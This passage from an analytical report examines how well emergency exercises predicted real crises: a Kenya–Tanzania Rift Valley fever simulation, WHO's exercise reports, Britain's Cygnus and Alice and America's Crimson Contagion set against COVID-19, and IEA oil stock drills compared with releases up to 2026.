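In the scenario, a virus resembling Rift Valley fever, a livestock disease that people can catch, had changed so that it could also spread from person to person. The exercise began on the afternoon of 11 June with requests to investigate possible cases on farms on both sides of the border, and rapid response teams went to the farms.

On the second morning, the teams reported back. Staff collected samples and sent out the mobile laboratories, while the press asked about dead animals and the effects on trade and tourism. More reports arrived from villages, health centres and national parks, and both countries activated their national emergency operations centres. Local abattoirs found infected animals. In the afternoon, health centres admitted patients, and a safari vehicle with a sick driver reached the border.

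On 13 June border staff had to deal with a truck of infected sheep, a vehicle carrying suspect meat and sick people crossing on foot. Evaluators also examined the preparations at the Nairobi and Kilimanjaro airports. The participants discussed the results on 14 June, and the organisers met for two more days the following week.

Villages had clear channels for reporting to local officials. The delays arose between the district, regional and national offices, and some regional offices had no clear role. The EAC's secretariat is supposed to coordinate the response when an outbreak crosses a border in the region, according to WHO's *United Republic of Tanzania and Kenya’s simulation of Rift Valley fever outbreak* (2021). But it learned of the outbreak late. The member countries did not know how to report to it, and it was unclear what would trigger its involvement. Knaggs also found the arrangements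 ambiguous about how much sovereign power the countries had given the secretariat.

With a better telephone list, the secretariat would have heard the news sooner, but its staff would still not have known what they were authorized to do. Knaggs recommended that the EAC define the triggers more clearly and make them widely known.

The field work exposed practical faults that a tabletop exercise would probably have missed. Kenya's national response team set off late because it had no contingency fund. The ambulance at Kilimanjaro airport did not work. Air traffic services passed on health warnings late and in a confused form. One Kenyan health centre tested a patient with suspected haemorrhagic fever only for malaria.

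The assessments of performance are less reliable. On 14 June a group of participants noted that Kenya's national operations centre was open only 12 hours a day because it was short of staff. At the organisers' meeting the following week, another group praised the same centre for being active around the clock. The organisers also listed the EAC's regional operations centre both as a good practice and as "non-operational". Knaggs does not say how long the delay in telling the secretariat lasted.

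Participants used real communication channels and labelled their messages as part of an exercise. This caused some confusion and missed replies, and Knaggs suggested that organisers consider a closed system. The IAEA had drawn the opposite lesson from its 2013 exercise in Morocco. The IAEA's advice seems better for testing notification, because giving everyone a working address in a closed system would hide the faults that JADE found. However, a closed system may suit beginners, and many people at Namanga had little or no experience of field exercises. Some waited for guidance from the organisers before responding to anything.

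### What 56 reports can show

Between February 2016 and December 2019, WHO supported 117 simulation exercises and 63 after-action reviews. Copper, Mayigane and colleagues analysed the results in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (2020), but could obtain reports on only 56 of the exercises and 42 of the reviews.

| WHO region | Exercise reports | Review reports |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 32 | 32 |
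| Europe | 12 | 5 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 8 | 3 |
| Western Pacific | 6 | 2 |
| South-East Asia | 2 | 0 |
| Americas | 1 | 0 |

The exercise column adds up to 61 because one exercise, with 33 countries from all six regions, counts once in each. That exercise is the only entry for the Americas. Copper and colleagues attribute Africa's large share to its frequent outbreaks and to the money and attention that followed the Ebola epidemics. Countries elsewhere may have held exercises without WHO's help and not reported them, so the table does not reliably show which regions rehearse most.

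There were 36 tabletop exercises, ten functional exercises, ten field or full-scale exercises and two drills. Two of the reports covered two types each. Cost is one likely reason tabletop exercises were the most common. Another is that countries were following WHO's advice to start with simple exercises, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Of the 56 scenarios, 46 were disease outbreaks, six were natural disasters and four were events caused by people. Ten exercises used a fictitious disease, nine used cholera and eight used Ebola. Only four exercises tested food safety, two tested the response to chemical events and one to a radiation emergency, and none of the reviews covered any of these. Such events require the most cooperation between health ministries and other bodies, so the exercises seldom tested command where it was likely to be hardest.

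More than 90 per cent of the exercises tested national emergency plans and coordination, 86 per cent tested communication with the public, and 80 per cent tested the contact points. Surveillance featured in 55 per cent and health services in 52 per cent, but 41 of the 42 reviews of real events examined health services. This difference makes sense because patients need treatment in a real outbreak, while officials can complete a tabletop exercise without arranging care for anyone.

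The most common weaknesses in emergency management were that important people were absent or poorly briefed, there was no unified command, and coordination structures were inadequate. In health services, the most common weaknesses were poor infection control, insufficient care and too little isolation of patients. Public communication suffered from weak contact with communities, inefficient information sharing and limited support from partners. The main strengths included regular meetings, good coordination between partners, early detection of cases and existing communication channels.

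Coordination appears on both lists, and Copper and colleagues do not say how many reports mentioned each point. They also combined exercises with reviews of real events, so readers cannot tell which problems the exercises revealed.

A smaller study by WHO staff, *After-action reviews and simulations exercises within the monitoring and evaluation framework* (Pei, Charles and colleagues, 2019), kept the exercises separate and examined 17 exercise reports from 2018. The most common gap, found in five reports, was that people did not understand their roles and responsibilities. Four reports described difficulties with coordination, four described staff who did not know the procedures, and two mentioned a lack of medical supplies. Only six reports listed any strengths, and in five of those the strengths were that plans and procedures existed, which governments could already report without holding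 an exercise.

These findings agree with what happened at Namanga, so unclear command was probably a fairly common problem. It is impossible to say how common, because 61 of the 117 exercise reports are missing. For example, tabletop exercises appear in 64 per cent of the available reports, but their true share could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the missing exercises was a tabletop, to 83 per cent, if all of them were. Any figure for how often command failed is at least as uncertain.

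The gaps are unlikely to be random. Copper and colleagues suspect that countries keep reports on nuclear, chemical and similar exercises secret for security reasons. A ministry may also be slower to submit a report that embarrasses it, which would make the available results too favourable. But well-prepared countries may not bother to report, which would have the opposite effect.

Even a complete set of reports would not show whether the exercises made countries safer. Every report that Pei and colleagues read contained clear recommendations, but nobody knew whether governments had carried them out. In December 2019 WHO held a meeting in Tunis to develop better ways to monitor and report on exercises and reviews.

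## 2020 to 2026: pandemic exercises judged against COVID-19

COVID-19 began to spread around the world within weeks of WHO's December 2019 meeting in Tunis. Officials had already run exercises that revealed many of the weaknesses the pandemic exposed, but they had not fixed them. The clearest evidence comes from Britain and the United States, which had each held a large pandemic exercise in the previous four years. Official investigators later examined what each exercise had led to.

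### Cygnus: week seven of an influenza pandemic

Britain's Exercise Cygnus took place from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, reported in *Annex B* (2020) that more than 950 people took part. They came from 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, where local public services jointly plan for emergencies. It was a functional exercise built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, and ministers chaired two of them.

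The invented disease, "swan flu", would infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers started the exercise in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Participants therefore had to cope with overloaded hospitals, but did not have to decide whether the country could stop the virus from spreading.

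Public Health England judged that the command structures were a sound basis for a response, but that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Nobody had an overview of the plans. The 2011 national influenza strategy referred to plans or organisations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on their staff's fading memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

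The exercise also raised questions about who should make certain decisions. If hospitals ran out of beds and staff, the health service might have to ration treatment according to who was most likely to benefit. Afterwards officials still had to settle what would trigger rationing and whether to decide on it nationally or locally. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments felt left out of some decisions, such as the release of an antiviral drug from the stockpile. This may have been partly because the organisers had left out the usual meetings of the four health ministers for logistical reasons.

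Capacity was a more serious problem. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care services could look after them. Public Health England had enough emergency managers to support the forums that took part, but not enough to support every forum in a real pandemic, so the exercise probably understated the staff shortage.

Public messages also conflicted. While NHS England announced that it would cancel all planned surgery, a regional office of Public Health England assured people that the country was "well prepared for Swan Flu".

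### What Britain had repaired by 2020

Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, four months after Cygnus and three years before the first lockdown. They agreed that the government should consider whether asking people outside essential services to stay at home would slow the virus, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024).

A minister said the government had accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020). The best example was a draft influenza bill, which gave ministers a basis for emergency legislation in 2020. The health service also held a smaller exercise, Pica, in September 2018 to cover family doctors and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out (NHS England, 2023).

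Recommendations that were "acted on" may not have been completed. *Annex A*, from the health department (DHSC), states that actions on all the recommendations "have been taken forward", which could describe a completed plan or one that officials had only begun.

Few people outside government could check, because the report was not public until a newspaper obtained it in May 2020, according to BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020). Peters reports in *Lloyd*, an article in the local government press, that the inquiry also heard that the government had kept the lessons secret from local government. Some councils had taken part through their forums, but the others could hardly prepare their care services for a problem they didn't know about.

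The clearest failure followed a much smaller exercise, Exercise Alice, which health officials in London held in February 2016. The scenario was an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had dealt with its MERS outbreak the previous year, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They also discussed using hotels for isolation and whether the state had the legal right to restrict people's movements.

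Alice produced 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but never did. Its most senior official told the inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of them. It had completed neither the South Korean paper nor the work on quarantine.

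In September 2020 the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier with a better understanding of the Asian response. Alice had not simulated a pandemic, so completing its actions would not have given Britain a full plan for COVID-19. But a briefing paper would have cost very little, and it would have covered the methods South Korea used to find and isolate cases in January 2020.

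The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the 2011 strategy was outdated and "was never in fact properly tested" (*Chair's statement M1*, 2024). Cygnus had 950 participants, but it tested whether services could cope with a severe influenza pandemic and left largely untested the strategy's assumption that the virus would spread. In 2020 the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy.

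### Crimson Contagion: confusion over who leads

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from 13 to 16 August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led it, after preparing participants with two tabletop exercises and a seminar. In the scenario, tourists carried a new bird flu virus home from China. The scenario's forecast for the United States was 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths.

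The organisers chose this design because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) normally runs disaster responses, and they wanted to see what would happen if another body did. The federal plans put HHS in the lead for a pandemic, but a 2003 presidential directive gave the leading role in domestic emergencies to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA. A 2016 directive allowed a department such as HHS to lead, but gave it no means of assigning tasks to other departments or paying them, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

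Participants therefore did not know whether to expect instructions from HHS or FEMA. Both agencies briefed the White House, and they tracked events on different computer systems. FEMA asked HHS for guidance on matters outside health, and often received no answer before the exercise ended.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022) describes how similar problems appeared a few months later.

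| Problem | In the exercise, August 2019 | In the pandemic, early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Participants were unsure whether HHS or FEMA was in charge | The lead passed from HHS to the Vice President on 26 February and to FEMA on 19 March |
| Money | HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately, but extra funds from Congress could take two months or more | HHS's two emergency funds were nearly empty, and the administration asked Congress for more on 24 February |
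| Protective equipment | American factories could not make enough, and imports would not fill the gap | The government signed its first large contracts on 21 March, and deliveries began in May |
| Supplies for states | States did not know how to request supplies, and most were unclear how the national stockpile would reach them | In March New Jersey received less than 5 per cent of the N95 masks it requested, while North Dakota requested none and received over 73,000 |

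The committee's majority staff wrote this account, which strongly criticises a president of the other party, so its judgement of individual decisions may be partisan. But HHS had documented the four weaknesses before the pandemic, when it had no political reason to exaggerate them.

HHS had little time to fix them. It completed a draft report, the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), in October 2019 and the final version in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. Several officials told the Senate committee that the findings came too late to use. HuffPost relayed a New York Times report that the administration had done little about many of the lessons.

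The officials' defence is convincing for equipment, since nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in five months. It is weaker for leadership, because the White House could have decided which agency would lead without building anything, and even before the exercise began officials had disagreed about what HHS's role meant.

An earlier exercise would have left more time to prepare for COVID-19. In 2017 FEMA staff proposed including a pandemic in the following year's national exercise, but HHS and other agencies decided that the government was not ready for one on that scale. Hurricanes also seemed the greater threat. A government that thinks it is not ready for an exercise probably has the most to learn from one, though it may be best to start with a smaller one.

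Crimson Contagion missed some important weaknesses. Its scenario began 47 days after the first American case, when WHO had already declared a pandemic and HHS a public health emergency. Participants knew which virus they faced and how far it had spread, so they did not practise making decisions without that information. When COVID-19 arrived, the government's first test kits were faulty, and the CDC had tested fewer than 1,200 people by the end of February 2020.

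### How influenza narrowed the planning

Official investigators in both countries criticised their governments for concentrating on influenza. The American disease control agency reported 15 pandemic exercises between 2010 and 2019, 13 of them about influenza. In Britain, Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, regretted the country's reliance on an influenza plan.

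The British record only partly supports this criticism. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists 13 important exercises between 2003 and 2018. Six concerned pandemic influenza, and five concerned SARS or MERS, both coronavirus diseases. British officials had therefore practised for coronaviruses almost as often as for influenza, but the inquiry lists none of the exercises as a rehearsal for a coronavirus pandemic. Officials treated influenza as the cause of pandemics and coronaviruses as a cause of limited outbreaks.

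This division affected what people practised. In Cygnus, the country had stocks of antiviral drugs and a vaccine on order, and the main task was to treat the sick until the vaccine arrived. At first there was no vaccine or proven drug for COVID-19, so slowing the spread was much more important. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry contrasts Britain with East Asian countries, where officials believed the right infrastructure could halt a virus.

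Officials had not seriously considered restrictions in advance, so they had not examined the harm restrictions might do. A British government board noted in April 2022 that the country's risk assessments still did not fully cover such measures. The first lockdown had contributed to a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020.

An influenza scenario can still reveal weaknesses that matter in any pandemic, such as the shortage of masks and the confusion between HHS and FEMA. The same exercise can therefore test supplies and command well even if it tests strategy poorly.

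### Europe's 357 recommendations

Between 2005 and 2018 the European Commission organised 17 exercises involving several countries, and two reviews during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Twelve of the exercises were tabletops, and participants worked from their command posts in the other five. The reports made 357 recommendations, of which 211 were for EU bodies alone, 64 for countries alone and 57 for both.

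About a quarter of these recommendations concerned coordinating duties under the International Health Regulations, and another fifth concerned emergency management and communication with the public. They often identified an existing tool or procedure that staff did not know about or used incorrectly. Researchers compared the recommendations with countries' scores under the regulations and found that the recommendations did not concentrate on the lowest-scoring areas.

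This supports using exercises alongside scores. It is weaker evidence that coordination was Europe's worst problem, because a meeting of officials from many countries tests coordination much better than it tests laboratories or hospital care.

The researchers also compared the recommendations with ten early lessons that the Commission drew from COVID-19 in 2021. Eight of the lessons resembled recommendations from earlier exercises or reviews. For example, a 2005 exercise called Common Ground led to a recommendation for an online system in which countries could enter data immediately during a crisis. Similar advice followed in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2018.

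Eight matches out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the 357 recommendations are vague and, among so many, a few are likely to resemble almost any lesson about sharing information or coordinating better. The comparison also leaves out the warnings that turned out not to matter. But the repeated advice about data is specific enough to show that officials knew of a real weakness for 15 years.

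Only six of the 19 reports named a body responsible for following up each recommendation. As with Exercise Alice, the people who wrote the recommendations often had no power to carry them out.

### Where rehearsal may have helped

The strongest British example is the emergency legislation. Cygnus participants listed the legal restrictions that ministers might need to lift in a pandemic, and officials developed the list into the draft bill. Without that earlier work, officials would probably have had to write more of the law in March 2020, when they had many other urgent tasks.

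An exercise may also have helped improve British care for very dangerous infections. In March 2015 hospitals practised receiving Ebola patients. They were confident about treating one patient but had serious difficulties with several at once. Shortly afterwards the health service set up a programme for such diseases, which opened four new centres for airborne infections. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa was another reason to create these centres. The inquiry calls the programme a notable success for small outbreaks, but the centres had only eight beds between them.

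The US exercise Crimson Contagion gave officials practice in working remotely. Of 29 federal bodies invited to an online meeting at short notice, 24 took part without significant technical problems. At the others, staff lacked laptops or too many people were trying to use the same secure network. It was useful to discover these problems seven months before many offices closed, but there is no record of how many agencies bought equipment as a result.

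South Korea and Taiwan both expanded testing quickly in 2020, which the inquiry attributes to what they built after their outbreaks of MERS and SARS. A deadly outbreak gives a government a stronger reason to spend money than an exercise does. Britain had tried to learn from South Korea's experience through Exercise Alice, without suffering a similar outbreak itself, but left the work unfinished.

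The effect of exercises on governments' responses to COVID-19 is very hard to measure. A government that holds many exercises may also have more money and staff, or more recent experience of epidemics, and any of these could explain a better response. After-action reports are also hard to compare. The National Academies found that the United States has no standard way of conducting after-action reviews or recording their findings, and that worries about liability can make the reports less revealing.

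The two national exercises, Cygnus and Alice, correctly identified several serious weaknesses, so better follow-up could have reduced some of the harm. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports Hallett's conclusion that better preparation would have spared Britain some of the pandemic's human and economic harm. That conclusion concerns preparation as a whole, and nobody has shown how much of the benefit would have come from completing the work that the two exercises identified.

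### Exercises since the pandemic

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to NEN's *Governments ‘failed citizens’ with flawed pandemic planning*. Each government should publish its findings within three months and an action plan within six. All the reports and plans should go into one online archive that emergency planners across the country can use. These deadlines address the secrecy that followed Cygnus, whose report is dated nine months after the exercise and was not made public for another three years.

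The UK Government (2025) published an update on the exercise and the release of findings in June 2025. That autumn it held Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest pandemic exercise, with the devolved governments and local services. Pegasus covered the emergence of a new disease, attempts to contain it, and the later effort to limit the damage. Participants had to make decisions before the virus was widespread, which corrected an important fault in Cygnus.

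WHO began its own exercise series, Polaris, in April 2025. For two days, more than 15 countries responded to an invented virus through their own emergency structures and exchanged information with WHO and one another. The exercise tested the Global Health Emergency Corps, a new arrangement for connecting national emergency leaders and sending experts where countries need them. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion had each tested one country's decisions. An exercise with many countries, like Polaris, can also show whether governments compete for the same experts.

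WHO is also trying to make national exercises more regular. *Building resilient health systems through simulation exercises* (Mayigane, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 331 exercises that WHO has supported since 2016, at least 214 of them after 2019. The paper criticises exercises that countries hold in isolation or without adequate follow-up. WHO now encourages each country to adopt a multi-year programme with trained organisers, increasingly difficult exercises and a system for tracking whether anyone uses the lessons.

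The main example is Morocco, where in October 2023 WHO and the health ministry trained 29 people to design exercises. The course ended with a two-day tabletop exercise, again on pandemic influenza, with groups representing health, aviation, the military, ports, veterinary services and communications. In a survey, 90 per cent of participants found the exercise valuable for pandemic planning and 85 per cent felt more confident about working with other sectors. Those answers show that participants liked the exercise, but not that Morocco is better prepared.

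Under the amended International Health Regulations, WHO's Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency" before a disease has spread widely, which gives organisers a harder decision to rehearse. An exercise on this power would have to start much earlier in the outbreak than Cygnus or Crimson Contagion did, when cases are few and the evidence is disputed. It would also have to give governments a reason to object to the declaration.

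## 1992 to 2026: oil emergency exercises compared with real stock releases

The IEA tested its oil-sharing system for the seventh and last time in 1992. Members had come to rely on coordinated stock releases instead, and the agency had to redesign its exercises completely, according to its entry in the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*. The Emergency Response Exercise (ERE), held partly by e-mail and partly in Paris, began in 2002. Members have released stocks together five times since 2005, and those decisions can be compared with the rehearsed ones.

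### From first warning to release

Delegates rehearse a procedure called the Initial Contingency Response Plan. Kearney (2014), in *Responding to major supply disruptions*, reproduces the agency's description of the steps:

1. Early in a disruption, or when one looks likely, the Secretariat sends every member a preliminary assessment, which warns them that a call for joint action may follow.
2. If the Executive Director decides that the situation justifies joint action, he or she sends members an Initial Assessment, which proposes a volume of oil to release in the first 30 days.
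3. The Executive Director and the deputy consult the members' representatives on the Governing Board directly.
4. If members agree, or do not object within a set period, the Executive Director issues a Notice of Activation and a press release.
5. Each government reports its intended contribution on a questionnaire and begins its measures within 15 days of the notice.
6. The Governing Board can meet within days of the Initial Assessment to consider further action. The Secretariat later recommends when to stop and how to rebuild stocks that have fallen below the 90-day minimum.

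The consultation can take as little as 24 hours, according to the IEA (2012). Silence counts as consent, so a government that is slow to reply does not hold up the others.

The second step has no time limit, and governments can reasonably disagree about how severe a disruption is and how long it may last, especially in the first week of a war.

### What delegates practise

The e-mail exercise begins at the second step. In the version that Kearney reproduces, the Secretariat sends delegates an invented crisis and a proposed response, and they usually have 24 hours to react. If they accept the proposal, the Secretariat asks what each country would contribute. Delegates get no warning of the exercise, whereas participants in the worldwide nuclear exercises knew the dates in advance.

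At least one later exercise, in February 2018, was probably easier because it began with a training session, which gave participants time to prepare. The 44 countries taking part then worked through the plan in real time, and the agency tested their communications and emergency data under time pressure (IEA, 2018).

The Paris session is a tabletop exercise. Delegates watch a film in the style of a television news report, acted by IEA staff, and then discuss the disruption in small groups. The groups compare their conclusions in a full meeting, where people from industry and the media also comment. An independent oil market expert, usually retired from the industry, leads the discussion. In November 2014, delegates dealt with three invented emergencies in two days (McAleavey, 2014, *IEA prepares for oil supply disruption scenarios*).

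Participation is voluntary, but all members generally take part. Their delegates range from new recruits to senior experts, and the more experienced ones lead the small groups. This is a sensible way to teach beginners but a poor test of what ministers would decide. Some of the most senior delegates also help design the exercise, so they may know more about the scenario than they would about a real crisis.

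Participants complete a survey afterwards, and the Secretariat and the members' committee on emergencies review the results in confidential meetings. Outsiders therefore cannot learn how many governments answered within 24 hours, or whether any refused to contribute.

### More than six years without a numbered exercise

The agency meant to hold an ERE every two years, and at first it kept close to that schedule. The sixth took place in November 2012, the seventh in November 2014, the eighth probably in 2016, and the ninth on 28 and 29 June 2018 (IEA, 2018). The February exercise has no number, but it resembles the e-mail half of the ERE, so the two events may have been parts of the same exercise.

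The tenth ERE did not take place until 19 November 2024, when more than 100 delegates met in Paris, according to the IEA. A two-year schedule would have included exercises in 2020 and 2022. The agency postponed the 2020 exercise because of COVID-19, which was a good reason not to bring delegates to Paris but a weaker reason to delay the part conducted by e-mail. In 2022 the agency was coordinating two real stock releases, which probably left little time for an exercise.

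Other exercises partly filled the gap. The IEA helped review exercises that APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, held in Australia in 2017 and Chile in 2019. In 2018 it took part in the first joint exercise of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. It also advises Thailand on a domestic exercise every year, and earlier held joint exercises with Thailand, India and China. These events trained officials in particular countries or regions, but did not require all IEA members to agree on a stock release.

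According to the agency, one of the ERE's main strengths is that it keeps the response system working despite staff turnover. By that reasoning, more than six years between exercises was too long, because an official who joined an energy ministry after June 2018 could have worked on both releases of 2022 without attending a numbered ERE. The next exercise was due in November 2026, but the agency does not appear to have held one by early December, when the largest release in its history was probably still under way.

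### Five releases

The delay in the table below runs from the start of the disruption to the members' decision. Volumes are in millions of barrels.

| Emergency | Start of disruption | Decision | Delay | Promised | Delivered | Time to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 days | 60 | 11.0 from the US reserve | 30 days planned at first |
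| Libyan civil war | Mid-February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 4 months | 60 | 30.6 from the US reserve | 30 days planned at first |
| Invasion of Ukraine, first release | 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 days | 60 | Just over 180 for both 2022 releases | See below |
| Invasion of Ukraine, second release | 24 February 2022 | 1 April 2022 | 36 days | 120 | Included above | About 6 months for the US reserve |
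| Iran war | 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 days | 400 | About 330 by 15 October 2026 | Unfinished after 218 days |

The delivery figures are less reliable than the dates. Some governments release stocks by lowering the minimum that companies must hold. The agency counts this as making oil available, even though a company may keep the oil in its tanks. In 2011 this method accounted for 22 million of the 60 million barrels. Buyers also don't have to take all the oil that governments offer, and Argus Media notes that they have sometimes taken less.

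The IEA's total for 2022 is also hard to reconcile with national figures. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) counts 180 million barrels from the American reserve alone that year, almost as much as the IEA reports for all its members. According to CORES's *Release for consumption*, Spain promised another 6 million from its stockholding agency. The IEA probably counted only part of the American release, so members probably put more oil on the market in 2022 than its total suggests.

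### Why some decisions took months

The size of the disruption does not explain the differences in delay. The IEA puts the peak loss at 1.5 million barrels a day after the 2005 hurricanes and 1.6 million during the Libyan war. Members acted within four days in 2005 but took about four months in 2011. They released nothing when a strike in Venezuela removed 2.6 million barrels a day in the winter of 2002–03.

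The procedure does not explain the delay over Libya either, since members could have completed the consultation in a day. A hurricane does sudden and visible damage, but during a civil war governments can hope that exports will soon resume or that other producers will make up the loss. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether members disagreed in 2011 or were all waiting. Either way, members spent most of the four months deciding whether to act. The e-mail exercise leaves out that stage because it begins after the Secretariat has proposed a release.

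The March 2026 decision followed a similar pattern, but faster. The war began on 28 February and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Exports through the strait fell to less than 10 per cent of their earlier level (Oil Review Middle East, *IEA Member countries to release emergency reserves*, 2026). Governments held an extraordinary meeting on 10 March (JPT, *IEA Vows Oil Release To Ease Pressure From Middle East Conflict*), and all 32 members agreed to the release the next day.

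Once governments met, they therefore decided about as quickly as delegates must in the e-mail exercise. The other ten days of the delay came before the meeting. Some of that time must have been spent assessing the damage and preparing a proposal, but governments also had a political reason to wait. The price of oil rose above $100 a barrel that week and then eased when President Donald Trump signalled that the war was nearly over, as Axios' *International agency announces historic oil release amid Iran war* (2026) reports. Governments that believed him could have concluded that a release was unnecessary.

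Members also gave different reasons for acting. The agency described the release as a response to lost supply, and under its rules high prices alone do not justify one. The Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) states that members had agreed to "President Trump's request to lower energy prices". Members still decided unanimously, but the difference could make it harder for them to agree on when to stop.

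### Seven months of deliveries

By 15 March, four days after the decision, the agency had collected the first national plans and published volumes for each region, and the total had reached about 412 million barrels (IEA, 2026). A country-by-country table published later that month raised the total to 426 million (IEA, 2026). Seven of the 30 countries in the table, including France and South Korea, had not yet specified which stocks they would use. Governments practise reporting this kind of information in the e-mail exercise, and the gaps were small for a release of this size.

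Members in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas planned to start at the end of March. The response plan's 15-day limit would have expired on 26 March, so some members may have been a few days late. Any delay was procedural and mattered little compared with what followed.

The March decision set no common finishing date and let each member release its oil over a period that suited its "national circumstances". This wording probably made it easier for 32 governments to agree within a day, but it left the agency with no deadline to enforce.

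The United States had promised 172 million barrels, about 40 per cent of the total, and expected delivery to take about 120 days. Deliveries began in late March, so they should have finished by late July. According to *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026), the US reserve held about 284 million barrels in October and would fall to roughly 243 million once the final barrels left. This implies that about 41 million barrels, almost a quarter of the American contribution, were still in storage more than two months after the planned finish.

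Physical limits may explain part of this delay. To finish in 120 days, the reserve had to release more than 1.4 million barrels a day. It was designed to release 4.4 million, but in 2022 releasing about 1 million a day required repeated emergency repairs. Commercial arrangements may also have contributed. The government lent the oil to companies, which must later return a larger amount, and it was still awarding contracts for 26 million barrels on 17 April, according to Oil & Energy's *Of Excursions and Exchanges*.

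By 15 October members had released about 330 million barrels, an average of 1.5 million a day since the decision. The strait had carried about 20 million a day before the war, so the original 400 million barrels would have replaced only 20 days of its normal traffic, even if members had delivered everything on time. The agency acknowledged in March that reopening the strait mattered more than the release.

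### The dispute over diesel

By the autumn diesel was in the shortest supply, because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and disrupted tankers. Crude oil made up 72 per cent of the volumes members had pledged by 15 March, and all of the American contribution. Extra crude helps little if refineries cannot process it. Governments still held more than 200 million barrels of diesel in October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026), but they had not agreed to release enough of it.

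Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports if other G7 members did not put more fuel on the market. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel, and five days later IEA members agreed to speed up their deliveries and prioritize diesel. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that analysts and some governments doubted that the 100 million barrels were new. Much of the volume was probably oil that members had promised in March.

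Fatih Birol, the agency's Executive Director, still had to write to governments on 11 October, urging those with unfulfilled pledges to hurry, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. He also asked every member to consider releasing more diesel. On 15 October the Governing Board agreed to release the remaining 100 million barrels or so promptly, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that the Board again made this commitment subject to national circumstances. The total would exceed 400 million barrels because some members had released, or intended to release, more than they promised.

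This delay was mainly political. Members could have given priority to diesel earlier, but a government that gives up diesel during a shortage risks higher prices and angry drivers at home. The threat of an export ban probably moved them faster than the agency's requests did. The IEA's public descriptions of its exercises include natural disasters and conflicts between countries, but not a member threatening to withhold fuel from the others. Delegates could rehearse such a threat at almost no extra cost, though their governments might object to an ally being shown making it.

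### Real use as a substitute for drills

Some of this record suggests that real emergencies keep the system in better condition than exercises do. A 2015 IEA presentation that discussed the Gulf of Mexico hurricanes included a slide headed "Real-life experience is priceless!" An earlier IEA presentation noted that companies had been strengthening refineries on the Gulf coast since Hurricane Katrina. An exercise seldom gives a company a strong enough reason to pay for such work.

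The American reserve was often on standby before 2017, but Congress then ordered sales every year until 2023, mostly to raise money. Its staff therefore had recent experience of moving oil when the large release of 2022 began. They met the government's targets for volume and timing without a major equipment failure, although pipes and pumps leaked and commercial terminals had to make room for the extra oil.

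However, real releases use up the stocks and wear out the equipment. By October 2026 the American reserve was at its lowest level since 1982. Engineers designed its underground salt caverns for five cycles of emptying and refilling, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Low Reserves and No Deal in Iran Could Spell Even Higher Prices* (2026). Most releases have emptied only part of the reserve, so they cause less wear than a full cycle. Officials and outside experts told GAO that the wear in 2022 was what they had expected, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright has since warned that drawing the reserve down too far could damage the caverns.

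Real use also does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. GAO calls the 2022 release an "unplanned stress test" and found that the Department of Energy had never formally evaluated it. Officials agreed that an evaluation would be useful but said other work had taken priority. One of the 2022 leaks was at the West Hackberry storage site. In February 2023 the department continued to defer all the renovation planned there to keep a $1.4 billion project within budget, and it later removed the site from the project.

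There is also little sign that practice speeds up the decision to act. Members took five days to decide on the first release of 2022 and 11 days to decide in 2026, despite having made two real decisions in 2022. The comparison is weak because the 2026 release was more than six times as large, and many of the officials may have changed jobs in the four years between.

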